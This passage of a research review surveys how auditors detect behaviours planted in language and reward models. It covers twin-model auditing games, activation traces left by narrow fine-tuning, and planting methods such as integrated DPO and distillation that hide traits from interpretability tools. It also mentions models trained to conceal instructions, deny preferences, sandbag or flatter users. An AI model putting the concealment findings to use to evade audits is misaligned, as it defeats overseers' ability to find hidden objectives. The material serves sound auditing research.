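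A different design pairs each planted model with a harmless twin as a control. In *Who's the Evil Twin?*, Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) trained two similar models, only one of which had an unwanted behaviour, and asked a blue team to identify which one. The International Conference on Machine Learning lists the study as *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*.

The game had six rounds. In the first, the models classified small images, and the planted ones labelled any image with a red triangle in the corner as a truck. On ordinary images, the twins' accuracy differed by an average of only 0.4 percentage points. The blue team's best method made tiny changes to images, chosen to increase a model's errors, and compared how the twins responded. It picked the planted twin 82% of the time, and 100% of the time after a hint that the altered training data contained too many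 trucks.

A method based on which pixels influenced the model was right for 11 of 15 pairs, and one that compared the twins' internal features was right for 9. Guessing would do at least that well about 6% and 30% of the time, respectively, so neither result is strong evidence. Even the best method never reconstructed the triangle, so it could identify the planted model but not explain what was wrong with it.

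The same method was also right every time in the second round, but this was an easy test. The red team had trained only one twin to resist small changes to images, and the method directly measured this difference.

The other four rounds used language models, and the blue team needed hints in most of them:

- **Hidden instructions.** One model had secret instructions and invented personal data about the user. The blue team recovered the full instructions in one case without a hint.
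- **False medical claims.** One model claimed that incurable diseases could be cured. After a hint to ask for stories about cancer patients, the team noticed that this model was more likely to write happy endings, but didn't work out the planted behaviour.
- **Brand promotion.** One model promoted Tide, a laundry detergent. The team discovered this by chatting with it and by testing prompts containing emojis, with a few hints.
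- **Missing knowledge.** The red team tried to remove everything one model knew about Harry Potter. A comparison of how well the twins predicted book titles revealed this, but only after a strong hint.

In the medical round, the blue team could identify the planted model without investigating its behaviour. The red team had added extra modules to that model but not to its twin, and the blue team saw the difference as soon as it looked at the architecture. A fair twin needs the same training procedure and the same number of updates, with harmless data in place of the planted examples.

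Choosing between two models is also easier than auditing one. Guessing gives the right answer half the time, so in a round with a single pair, only a correct description of the behaviour is convincing evidence. Developers rarely have a harmless but otherwise similar model for comparison, though they often have an earlier version of the same model.

### What changes when the objective is in a policy

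All of these games plant objectives in models that act or write, not in models that assign rewards. Even in the first game, whose planted objective concerns reward models, the biases existed only in the training documents, and nobody examined a reward model that had them. A team that succeeded had learned a policy's objective, not a reward model's preferences.

The most successful AuditBench tools don't transfer to reward models. Text completion, user sampling and prefilling all need a model that produces text, as does an introspection adapter. Probes, sparse autoencoders and other methods that read activations could work on both policies and reward models, but these games tested them only on policies.

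Reward models should be easier to audit than policies in some ways. An investigator who suspects a preference for chocolate can compare the scores of two recipes that differ only in whether they include it. Auditing a policy requires finding prompts that bring out the behaviour, and may take many samples if the behaviour is rare. A reward model also can't be trained to deny its preferences in conversation, which removes much of the difficulty that concealment training adds to these auditing games.

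Grading also changes. With a policy, researchers have to rely on how often the planted behaviour appears, and either a general objective or separate habits can produce the same behaviour. The training code for the rebuilt model from the first game contains an exact reward, but the model's behaviour doesn't show which of the two it learned.

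## How the method of planting changes what the tools find

AuditBench's tools found a behaviour far more easily in models that learned it from documents than in models that learned it from demonstrations. Part of that gap may arise because training changes a network in ways that a tool can detect regardless of what the model has learned to do. Several studies have tested how much the planting method matters.

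### The traces of narrow training

Researchers usually plant a trait by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. The data are often narrow, with thousands of texts about the one thing they want to plant. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 unrelated texts through planted models and the models they came from. At each of the first five positions in the text, they calculated the average difference in the middle layer's activations:

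$$\bar\delta_j = \mathbb{E}\big[h_j^{\text{planted}} - h_j^{\text{original}}\big]$$

The difference often revealed the planted trait, even though the texts had nothing to do with it. When the researchers converted the difference into words, they got "culinary" for a model trained on false facts about baking cakes. For a model that had picked up a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers, the top ten words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers added the difference back into a model as it wrote, the text resembled the model's training data.

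The researchers gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each model had been trained for. Across 33 models with planted objectives, the agent did more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models at identifying the broad objective, and over 30 times as well at identifying specific details.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace comes from the models overfitting to what all their training texts have in common. When they removed the constant difference, the models got worse at predicting their training data and better at predicting unrelated text. Mixing unrelated texts into the training data removed most of the trace, but sometimes also made the model learn the objective less well.

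A tool that detects "cake" in a model trained on a single subject may have found only that subject, and not that the model recommends baking at 450°F. A tool that relies on this trace could do well in planted tests but fail on the ordinary models it is meant to interpret, because developers train those on broad data.

### Seven ways to plant the same trait

Szablewski and colleagues tested this by planting each of three harmless traits in several ways. The traits were believing eight false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military. The team planted them all in two small language models, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, each with about a billion parameters.

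In six of their seven methods, the researchers further trained a finished model on documents that imply the trait, on conversations that demonstrate it, or with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. They used each kind of data alone and mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data.

The seventh method, integrated DPO, plants the trait during the model's normal training. OLMo's developers publish all their training data, so the researchers could go back to the version of the model from before its preference training. They rewrote or added less than 2.5% of the roughly 378,000 preference pairs, then reran the preference training. They wanted to approximate how a model might acquire an odd trait by accident, from a few slanted examples among many ordinary ones. Including repeats with other data and other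 training orders, the study produced 61 models.

### Why the behaviour rates have to match

Suppose training on demonstrations produces a model that mentions submarines in 90% of military conversations, and training on documents produces one that does so in 30%. Almost any tool will find the trait more easily in the first model. A researcher comparing the two might conclude that demonstrations leave clearer traces, when the trait was only easier to find because it was stronger.

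Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until models planted with the same trait showed it at similar rates. On 435 test prompts, the OLMo submarine models used in the main comparison showed the trait in 75–81% of responses, the cake models in 23–31%, and the Italian food models in 9–15%. Before planting, the rates were 21%, 3% and 3%. AuditBench did not match its models in this way, so some of the gap it found between documents and demonstrations may reflect differences in how strongly the models show their behaviours.

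The researchers also checked whether the trait appeared outside its intended context. On 1,000 ordinary prompts, none of the trained models in the main results showed it more than 1% of the time. An AI investigator then read ordinary outputs and tried to guess the trait. It did moderately well on the OLMo submarine models trained on documents, so the researchers left those out of the main comparison.

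Models that show the planted behaviour at similar rates can still differ in how they were trained. Training the cake model only on documents took 960 examples, while training it only on demonstrations took 3,584 to reach a similar rate. Comparing planting methods therefore also means comparing different data, learning rates and training lengths.

### How the study scored the tools

All four main tools worked on the differences between a planted model's activations and those of a reference model. By default, the reference was the version of the model from before the planting stage.

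To test activation oracles, the researchers collected the differences on 20 prompts unrelated to the trait and asked an oracle to describe them. An investigator who didn't know the trait read 250 descriptions at a time and named a suspected trait. Accuracy is the share of verdicts in which a judge accepted the investigator's answer, at the better of two layers.

The researchers steered the model by adding the average difference to its activations at the greatest strength that still gave coherent text. An investigator compared steered and unsteered responses and proposed a trait, which a judge rated from 1 to 5 for relevance.

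The logit lens turns the difference at each position into a probability for every word in the model's vocabulary. A judge marks which of the top 100 words relate to the trait, and the score is

$$\text{MCP} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{j\in P}\ \sum_{w\,\in\,\text{relevant}_j} p_j(w)$$

where P is a set of 35 positions around the start of the response and $p_j(w)$ is the probability of word w at position j. The Jacobian lens uses the same score but first corrects for what later layers do to the activations. It estimates the average effect of a small change in a middle layer on the final layer, and applies this before reading off the words. At the last layer the two lenses are identical.

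The lens scores are more generous to the tool than the others, because the judge who marks the words already knows the trait.

### Same behaviour, different readability

The tools' success varied enormously between models that behaved alike. This table gives the OLMo logit-lens scores, taking the best of three layers.

| Planting method | Submarine behaviour rate | Score with reference | Score without reference | Cake behaviour rate | Score with reference |
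|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 3.4% | 0.08% | 30.6% | 0.20% |
| DPO, mixed | 77.5% | 9.5% | 0.05% | 29.7% | 0.03% |
| DPO, unmixed | 74.9% | 20.8% | 0.05% | 28.5% | 0.07% |
| Demonstrations, mixed | 76.6% | 16.2% | 0.02% | 29.0% | 0.01% |
| Demonstrations, unmixed | 75.2% | 68.7% | 0.02% | 30.6% | 0.04% |
| Documents, mixed | – | – | – | 24.4% | 2.1% |
| Documents, unmixed | – | – | – | 23.4% | 2.4% |

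With a reference model, the submarine trait is 20 times more visible after unmixed demonstrations than after integrated DPO. But unmixed demonstrations leave almost no trace of the cake facts, which show up best after training on documents. Testing only one trait would have led to the wrong general conclusion about which training method makes traits easiest to detect.

The choice of layer matters as much. The model that scores 68.7% at the last layer scores only 0.3% one layer earlier, the lowest of the five submarine models. The unmixed DPO model scores highest at that earlier layer, with 10.1%.

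Models trained with integrated DPO had the lowest or second-lowest activation oracle and steering scores for nearly every trait on both base models. Oracles succeeded 10.8% of the time on these models, compared with 41.1% across all the trained models. An apparent exception is the logit lens's highest score, which was on the integrated version of the Italian food model but came from the middle layer, where the researchers found that no Italian food score rose above the noise floor.

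Sparse autoencoders did so badly that the researchers left them out of the main results. On unrelated prompts, only one of 12 Gemma models scored above the noise floor, and barely (0.062 against 0.057). The autoencoders did better on military prompts, where all five submarine models tested scored above the floor, but an auditor would have to know which subject to ask about.

### Learning the trait from another model

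Szablewski and colleagues also passed the traits on by distillation. A teacher model with a planted trait answered prompts on the relevant subject, and a student model learned to imitate the answers. Each student started from the other base model, because a student built on the same model as its teacher can pick up traits from seemingly unrelated data, as happened when the number lists produced a love of cats. The researchers trained 96 students and again matched the behaviour rates.

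Oracles succeeded on 16.3% of attempts with the students of trained teachers. The teacher's own training made a large difference:

| Teacher's training | Oracle accuracy on students |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 28.9% |
| Documents | 21.7% |
| DPO on the finished model | 6.0% |
| Integrated DPO | 4.8% |

The researchers suggest that the original training texts have an unnatural style, which leaves its own trace in models trained on them. A student model is not trained on those texts. It learns the trait from a teacher model's ordinary answers, most of which look like any other model's. Distilling from a DPO-trained teacher also takes much less compute than repeating a whole stage of training, and the resulting models are at least as hard to interpret.

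Distillation doesn't always hide a trait. Some teachers were instructed to show the trait instead of having it planted in their weights, and oracles were unusually good at identifying it in their students. But those teachers also showed the trait on up to 12.5% of unrelated prompts, which may have made it easier to identify in their students.

### Mixing, training order and the reference model

Minder and colleagues had found that mixing in even a little unrelated data reliably weakened the traces. Szablewski and colleagues mixed in equal amounts and found no reliable weakening. In eight oracle comparisons on OLMo, mixing clearly lowered accuracy in two, clearly raised it in two, and made little difference in four.

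Matching the models on behaviour rate may explain some of this. If mixing weakens the trait as well as the trace, holding the behaviour rate fixed requires longer training, which may restore some of the trace. The mixed DPO cake model was trained on about 6,750 planted examples, compared with 2,688 for the unmixed one. The unrelated data were also less varied than intended, because about 36% of the examples in the dataset used for mixing demonstrations and DPO pairs were duplicates.

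Replacing adapted submarine data with fully synthetic data had a clearer effect. The models behaved the same, but the tools generally found less.

Chance differences in training seem too small to explain these results. The researchers trained each cake model on OLMo with three orderings of the data, and the scores barely changed. This is limited evidence, because most tools could barely detect the cake facts, and scores near zero have little room to vary. They did not repeat the test with submarines. Switching from OLMo to Gemma did change which planting methods were easiest for the tools to read.

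Without a reference model, the logit lens almost stopped working. Its score for unmixed submarine demonstrations fell from 68.7% to 0.02%. Auditing a finished model without a reference model is therefore much harder than most of these tests.

### Damage that the behaviour rate misses

The training that plants a trait can also damage the model, making it a poor stand-in for a working model even if it shows the trait at the right rate. Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, found that almost every planted model they tested had less coherent preferences than the model it came from. Some became considerably worse at following instructions even though they kept their scores on standard knowledge tests.

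*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes a measure called μ-decisiveness. The model is asked which of two things it feels more positively about, using pairs from a pool of 500. A single preference scale fitted to the answers gives a probability $\hat P(i>j)$ that the model prefers i to j. Decisiveness is the average of $|2\hat P(i>j)-1|$ over all pairs. A pair with a probability of 0.9 contributes 0.8, and one with a probability of 0.5 contributes 0.

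Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose three criteria for a valid planted model. It must show the planted behaviour when the trigger is present and rarely when it is absent. It must keep the original model's abilities, which they measure with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, 80 chat questions graded by a language model. Its outputs and activations must also look natural.

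They measure naturalness in two ways. A judge sees examples of the planted and original models' reasoning on school maths problems, then guesses which model wrote a new piece. The score is 2(1 − d), capped at 1, where d is the judge's accuracy, so chance accuracy gives a score of 1 and 77% accuracy gives 0.46. They also repeat Minder and colleagues' test on activations, counting the share of words that relate to the planted objective.

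That second measure confirmed the earlier finding on some of the Lottery study's own models. For the cake models trained on documents, 23–25% of the words revealed the subject, compared with almost none for the other cake models. Mixing in unrelated text didn't help, and the cake model trained on mixed demonstrations scored lower on MT-Bench (3.85) than the unmixed version (5.14) or the original (5.34).

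### Pando's models, retrained

The same researchers took 80 of Pando's car-purchase models, which answer yes or no according to a hidden decision tree, and planted the same trees again with DPO. They required at least 95% accuracy on the rule, as the original study had.

The released models had lost about 14% of their MT-Bench score, and the judge recognised their reasoning 76–78% of the time. When asked to explain a decision, one of them gave no reason because it had learned to answer with a single word. After retraining, MT-Bench losses fell to 5–8%, and the judge did little better than chance, at 53–58%.

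The researchers then reran nine methods of recovering the rule. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Changes in the four validity measures explained 25% of the variation in its improvement, beyond what tree depth explained. Circuit tracing showed a similar but less stable link, and the other seven methods showed none that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

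One example suggests how this could happen. A hidden tree mostly rejected BMWs. Across six rejected BMWs, brand names appeared among the logit lens's top ten words 13 times in the original model and 64 times in the retrained model. In the retrained model, they disappeared for the two BMWs it accepted. With this output, an investigator usually recovered a rule about brand and price instead of price alone, and average accuracy rose from 56% to 76%.

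In a simpler analysis, the original models with better general abilities were easier to audit with almost every tool. This nearly misled the researchers, but the same pattern held for an investigator with no tool, who saw only ten inputs and the model's answers. Those answers all followed the rule, so the model's chat ability could not have affected them.

The correlations came mostly from differences between the rules. Some trees look complicated but reduce to one condition because both sides of a branch give the same answer. Such a rule is easier to guess, and planting it does less damage. When the researchers accounted for this, the correlations almost disappeared.

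Comparing two versions of the same model removes most of this problem, since both follow the same rule. Some of it may remain, because a complicated rule does more damage the first time, which gives retraining more to repair. A complicated rule also leaves more room for a tool's accuracy to change.

### Less damaged models that are easier to read

Wang, Bau and Wallace found a stronger correlation in 19 of the Lottery study's OLMo models. After they subtracted the average for each trait, the rank correlation between a model's MMLU score and the logit lens's success was 0.76, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.39 to 0.92. The correlation with MT-Bench was 0.61. The logit lens tended to work better on models that had kept more of their general ability.

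The result holds only when the logit lens is used without a reference model. With one, the correlation with MMLU was 0.16. For activation oracles, the correlation was −0.08 with a reference model and −0.31 without. The authors also attribute most of the 0.76 to models trained with DPO, which did better than the rest on both MMLU and the logit lens. The correlation is therefore closer to a comparison of two groups than a steady relationship across 19 models.

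When computed without a reference, the submarine models' scores are only 0.02% to 0.08%, no higher than the noise floor that Szablewski and colleagues estimated. The words that produced these scores include "ships" and "Mines", but also "/sub", "/nav" and "rail", which could come from computer code. Counting the same words in OLMo before the planting would show how many of them have anything to do with submarines.

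### Moving the weights back

If training causes damage, one remedy is to undo part of it. Wang, Bau and Wallace blend the weights of the planted model with those of the original:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_0 + q\,W_{\text{planted}}$$

The result is the planted model at q = 1 and the original model at q = 0. If training moved a weight from 0.10 to 0.30, setting q = 0.8 gives 0.26. The method works if lowering q reduces the damage faster than it weakens the trait.

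They tried this on a new set of models based on Llama 3.1 8B, each with a different bias in answering medical questions. One diagnoses rheumatoid arthritis too readily in women, another recommends aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third tends to recommend low doses for Asian patients. The training data included matched cases where the patient belonged to a different group and the answer was the ordinary one, so that each model would learn to respond to the trigger.

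In one model with the age bias, reducing q from 1 to 0.8 left the bias intact. It appeared in 74–76% of test cases, compared with 72%. The bias fell below the researchers' threshold of 60% only when q was 0.6 or lower. Over the whole range of q they tested, medical accuracy rose from 82% to 97% of the original model's.

Blended models had the best average validity score for every bias, but the margins were small. On age, they scored 0.970 against 0.958 for plain DPO, and the gaps were smaller on the other two biases. Training method mattered more, as DPO models kept 10 to 17 percentage points more of the original model's medical accuracy than models trained to imitate the biased answers.

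Adding chat data made the models' reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, because the models copied the chat style. With one chat dataset, 11.1% of their reasoning traces used bullet lists, compared with 1.5% for the original. The paper advises against mixing in chat data without a specific reason. This doesn't contradict Minder and colleagues' argument for mixing, because the unmixed models had almost no readable traces of their training to remove.

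### Auditing the medical models

An AI auditor then investigated the 163 models that had learned their bias well enough. It began with ten of each model's answers, could ask the model its own questions, and in some runs had a white-box tool. Another model rated the auditor's conclusion from 1 to 5.

The race bias was easiest to find and the age bias hardest, largely because of what the models wrote in their reasoning. When the models gave a biased answer, their reasoning cited the patient's race 79% of the time, sex 44% and age only 9%. Across the models, how often a model's reasoning cited the trait behind its bias had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the auditor's success without white-box tools.

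All three white-box tools helped with race, but steering towards honesty lowered the average score for age by 0.21 points. In one case, the steered model invented a patient's use of lithium. The auditor spent one entire investigation on a supposed link between bipolar disorder and lithium, and it never tested age in any of its investigations.

The link between validity and readability depended on the bias. Race-biased models with better medical accuracy produced more relevant words under the Jacobian lens (a correlation of 0.49), while gender-biased models with better chat ability produced fewer (−0.40). Of the 60 correlations the paper reports between the auditor's final scores and the validity measures, only one survived correction for multiple tests, and it was negative. The evidence that validity predicts audit success is therefore much weaker than the paper's summary suggests.

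The auditor was told that a model might be unbiased, but every model it examined had a planted bias, so its false positive rate is unknown. Without a white-box tool, it used only 3.4 of its 15 turns on average, so an auditor that used more turns might have found more.

### Whether the two studies conflict

The Lottery study suggests that planting a trait realistically hides it, while Wang, Bau and Wallace suggest that a healthier model can be easier to read. Both can be true because the two claims are based on tools that examine different things.

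The Lottery study applied oracles and steering to the difference between two models. Narrow training pushes that difference in one direction, which makes it easy to read. Integrated training mixes the trait with hundreds of thousands of other training examples, so the difference contains much besides the trait. A logit lens without a reference model reads the whole model instead of the difference, so damage to the model's general knowledge could plausibly obscure the words that would reveal the trait.

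The submarine models show both patterns. When the auditor has a reference to compare against, the logit lens scores integrated DPO lowest and unmixed demonstrations highest. Without a reference, integrated DPO scores highest and both kinds of demonstration score lowest. The integrated model, which kept its full MMLU score, is therefore the hardest or the easiest to read depending on whether the auditor has a reference.

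The evidence that integrated models are hard to read is stronger than the evidence for the advantage of healthy models. The difficulty recurred across three traits, two base models and two blind tools, while the advantage rests mainly on very small logit-lens scores and on Pando's yes-or-no rules. Neither study tested large models. Similarity to the original model is also only a stand-in for realism, because a model could match the original on every benchmark and still hold its planted trait differently from any naturally acquired one.

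### What a planted test should report

These results suggest several checks for anyone who tests a tool on planted models:

- **Behaviour rates** with and without the trigger, matched between any models that the test compares.
- **Damage**, measured against the original model. Sheshadri and colleagues checked three of their retrained models and found that they kept 95.4% of the original's ability to follow instructions.
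- **Traces on unrelated text**, which show whether a tool could succeed by reading the subject of the training data.
- **Several planting methods**, including at least one hard case such as integrated training or distillation from a DPO-trained teacher.
- **An unplanted control**, trained by the same method on ordinary data.
- **The tool's advantages**, including access to a reference model and how the researchers chose the layer.

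Basani, Tan and Li warn in *Brittle Model Organisms Obstructs Deception Elicitation Work* that audit methods based on fine-tuning can erase the deception they are supposed to expose. If a model stops lying after such an audit, the method may have drawn out the truth or simply removed the trait. A tool that changes the model's weights therefore needs an extra check, and measuring the behaviour rate again afterwards would help to tell these outcomes apart.

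Some researchers have begun to adopt such checks. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) scores models that hide their ability to find difficult software vulnerabilities. It measures how selectively the models underperform, whether they keep the hidden knowledge, and how coherent their preferences are. None of the models fully passed the knowledge test, partly because the original model couldn't reliably find the difficult vulnerabilities either.

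### Whether this applies to reward models

These studies all tested models that write text, not reward models. The DPO models are probably the most similar to a planted reward model, since they learn from the same kind of preference pairs. If reward models behave like them, a bonus for lists would be harder to find when planted in 2% of a large preference dataset than when planted by training a finished reward model only on pairs about lists. A test that used only the second method would then overstate how well the tools work.

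Most of the checks have simple equivalents for reward models. Researchers can match how much a list raises the score instead of matching behaviour rates, and measure accuracy on ordinary comparisons instead of chat ability. They should also be able to blend the weights of a planted reward model with those of an unplanted one trained from the same starting point.

Using the original language model as the reference for a reward model would reveal everything that reward training changed, and the list bonus is a small part of that. A control reward model trained on the unaltered pairs would isolate the bonus better. Szablewski and colleagues tried a similar substitution with their language models, using a reference that had gone through the same preference training without the planted data. Oracle and steering results often stayed about the same, but logit-lens results changed a great deal.

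Distillation would also be easy to try. A student reward model could learn from a planted teacher's scores on ordinary responses, without training on the altered pairs. The student would probably acquire some of the list bonus, but it is unclear whether the bonus would be as hard to find as the preference for Italian food was in the language models.

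## Studies of working reward models with no planted answer

Researchers who study working reward models have no planted answer to check a tool against. They check instead whether the tool finds a bias that earlier work has documented, whether people or another model disagree with the scores, or whether changing the suspected feature changes the score. All of these checks can expose a false finding, but they are much worse at showing what a tool has missed.

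### Scoring every one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer. The vocabularies contain about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens. Because the search tried every one-token response, it couldn't miss any. The highest-scoring answers are the optimal tokens and the lowest-scoring ones are the pessimal tokens.

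For one small model, the highest-scoring tokens included "LOVE" and "HOPE", and the lowest-scoring included "killers", "ransomware" and, more surprisingly, "pathologist". These results are certain for one-token answers to that prompt. But reward models learn from comparisons of whole responses, so an odd score for a single word may not carry over to a paragraph that contains it. Longer answers required a search that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the score, which can miss the most extreme answers.

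The study checked whether the scores were sensible by comparing them with rankings from EloEverything, a website where more than 12,000 people had compared pairs of things, people and ideas. The average Kendall's tau between a reward model and the human ranking was 0.29, which means they put about 65% of pairs in the same order. Two reward models agreed with each other on about 78% of pairs. People ranked "Universe" first, but the models ranked it 320th on average.

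The most troubling difference was for "Black people", which people ranked about 203rd of more than 7,000 items and the models ranked 6,591st on average. The disagreement alone doesn't show the cause, because the website's users weren't a representative sample and they also saw pictures. Christian and colleagues suggest that training against harmful content may have taught the models to avoid naming identity groups. The longer searches offer some support, because "Jews" appeared among the lowest-scoring answers to both the "greatest thing" prompt and a "worst thing" prompt. If the models had only assigned a low value to the group, it should have scored highly on the "worst thing" prompt. Testing the explanation properly would require comparing reward models trained with and without the data on harmful content.

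The study also found that common words scored significantly higher than rare ones in all ten models when the prompt asked for the "best" thing. But common words tend to be more positive, and after the researchers accounted for this, the effect remained significant in only two models. On the "worst thing" prompt, it remained significant in eight.

### Tracing a preference to the base model

One developer trained two reward models on the same preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama-based model to variations of "Freedom". *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether this difference was systematic.

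The study used word lists that psychologists had compiled for two broad kinds of value. Agency covers individual goals ("success", "ability"), and communion covers relationships ("love", "family"). Across ten reward models and 54 prompts, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and communion words lower. Half the prompts asked for the worst thing instead of the best, and on those the pattern reversed, as it should if the rankings reflect values.

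This reversal is a useful control. The researchers also tested words for authority, loyalty and sanctity, and for these the two families differed in the same direction on both positive and negative prompts. If Gemma models rank loyalty words higher as both the best and the worst thing, they may just favour those words as answers. Without the negative prompts, this would have looked like another difference in values.

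The finding is also only relative. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama models, compared with five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma models. A tool that reported "prefers agency to communion" for a typical Llama reward model would therefore be wrong about its top answers.

The researchers found the same difference in the word probabilities of the Gemma and Llama language models, even before any training on preferences. To compare two language models directly, they treated one as if reward training had produced it from the other, using the log ratio of probabilities that inverse reinforcement learning also relies on. The plain ratio gives too much weight to tokens that neither model would ever write, so they multiplied it by the token's average probability:

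$$\text{MWLR} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p)$$

Here p and q are the token's probabilities in the two models. If a word rises from 2% to 40%, its score is 0.21 × 3.0, or about 0.63. If a junk token rises from one in a trillion to one in a hundred million, the log ratio is about three times as large, but the score is only about 0.00000005.

They chose this formula with a planted test. They trained a small Gemma language model to answer the positive prompts with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". The formula ranked all ten words at the top, as did three of the seven alternatives. But the test was very easy, because the planted model answered every test prompt with one of the ten words. It shows that the formula ignores junk tokens, but doesn't show that it can detect a subtle difference in values.

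The best evidence comes from an experiment that varied the base model. Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Gemma and Llama on identical data with identical settings. The gap between the two was widest early in training. It had narrowed but remained after about 77,000 preference pairs from one dataset. Roughly 100,000 pairs from a second dataset largely removed it. A reward model based on Qwen, a Chinese language model, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs.

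This experiment shows that the choice of base model affects the reward, although the models differ in size and vocabulary as well as pretraining data. It can't detect differences in values that the word lists don't cover. The result matters for planted tests because a planted reward model also inherits preferences from its base model. A tool might correctly report an inherited preference that no training pair contained, and a grader would count it as a false finding.

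### Testing for documented biases

*One Bias After Another* measured already documented biases in five reward models. Three are from the Skywork-V2 family, one is from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and one is an older model based on DeBERTa. The main tests used questions with known answers, so the researchers could tell which response deserved the higher score.

The length test used school maths problems. It paired an incorrect answer of ordinary length with a correct answer that was either similar in length or nearly three times as long. Length shouldn't affect how often the reward model picks the correct answer. The last column shows the result after an attempt to remove the bias.

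| Reward model | Ordinary correct answer preferred | Long correct answer preferred | Long correct answer, after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

Only the oldest model had the familiar bias towards long answers. The other four penalised length, possibly because their developers had curated the training data to remove that bias. A grader who relied on the literature would have expected all five models to reward length, and so would have marked the correct answer wrong for four of them.

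The answer also depends on how researchers measure the bias. For the AllenAI model, length and reward correlated at +0.37 across the varied prompts of the RewardBench 2 benchmark, but at −0.06 among answers to the same prompt in another dataset. So a documented bias is a reliable answer key only after someone has measured it in the same model on similar inputs.

The study found four other biases:

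- **Overconfidence.** Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points.
- **Order.** When the prompt listed the possible answers, accuracy depended on where the correct one came. DeBERTa favoured the last option, and the other models tended to favour the first over the last.
- **Sycophancy.** The researchers selected questions that each reward model had ranked correctly and added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. The models then preferred the response that agreed with the user in 24% to 63% of cases.
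- **Style.** All five models tended to give higher rewards to text that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct found more probable than other language models did. The correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.37.

The evidence for the style bias is the weakest because the comparison didn't control for quality. Text that resembles Qwen's might be better on average.

### Where a linear fix works

The fix assumes that a bias corresponds to one direction in the reward model's activations. For length, the researchers averaged the activations for long correct answers, subtracted the average for shorter ones, and scaled the result to a vector **p** of length 1. They then removed that direction from each activation vector **h**:

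$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \alpha(\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

With α = 1, the new vector has no component along **p**. If the score changes as predicted, this is stronger evidence than a successful probe because it shows that the reward depends on that direction.

The fix brought accuracy on long answers closer to accuracy on ordinary ones in all five models, though the improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B wasn't significant. It also reduced the average penalty for uncertainty to below 2 points in every model. It clearly helped with order in only some models.

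Reducing a bias doesn't necessarily improve a reward model's judgement. Before the fix, Skywork-Llama-8B always preferred a direct correct answer to a hedged one on multiple-choice maths questions. Ideally, it would keep doing so on questions it ranks correctly and prefer the hedge on those it gets wrong. After the fix, it preferred the direct answer 60% of the time on questions it ranked correctly and 51% of the time on those it got wrong. The separation was much better on a general-knowledge dataset, at 74% and 23%.

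The researchers also had each reward model choose the best of 64 answers to each maths problem. Removing the length direction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. No other model's accuracy changed by more than 0.2 percentage points.

The fix did not reliably reduce sycophancy. On maths questions, the share of wrong suggestions the AllenAI model agreed with rose from 76% to 89%. When it had ranked the answers wrongly, it accepted a correct suggestion only 28% of the time, down from 96%. Other models became less sycophantic on some datasets, but usually also accepted fewer correct suggestions. A linear classifier had trouble distinguishing harmful from helpful agreement in the activations, so harmful agreement may not have a single direction that could be removed.

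The behavioural test had already shown that the reward models were sycophantic, so this failure counts against the tool. Without that test, the researchers might have seen that the fix did nothing useful and concluded that there was no bias to find.

### Explanations that survive two edits

An intervention can also test an explanation that appears in no earlier study. He et al. ask a language model, the explainer, why a reward model scored one response above another. They accept an explanation only if it passes their two-way test of adding and removing the named feature.

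They first trained the explainer to imitate GPT-4o's explanations. They then had it propose several explanations for each of 4,000 pairs of responses, ran both edits, and trained it to prefer explanations that passed. This table shows the success rates before and after that second stage, with Qwen3-4B as the explainer.

| Reward model | Adding raises the score | Removing lowers the score | Both | Both, using GPT-4o |
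|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 45.0% → 65.3% | 42.5% → 58.6% | 32.3% → 48.4% | 35.6% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 39.8% → 59.4% | 35.0% → 51.7% | 27.1% → 41.4% | 35.0% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 48.5% → 55.8% | 46.5% → 53.3% | 38.0% → 42.9% | 38.1% |

Training helped for every reward model, but more than half of the explanations still failed. The test is fairly lenient, because any change in the right direction counts, however small. If an irrelevant edit is equally likely to raise or lower the score, a useless explanation will pass on both edits about a quarter of the time. An older method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes passed 19–23% of the time.

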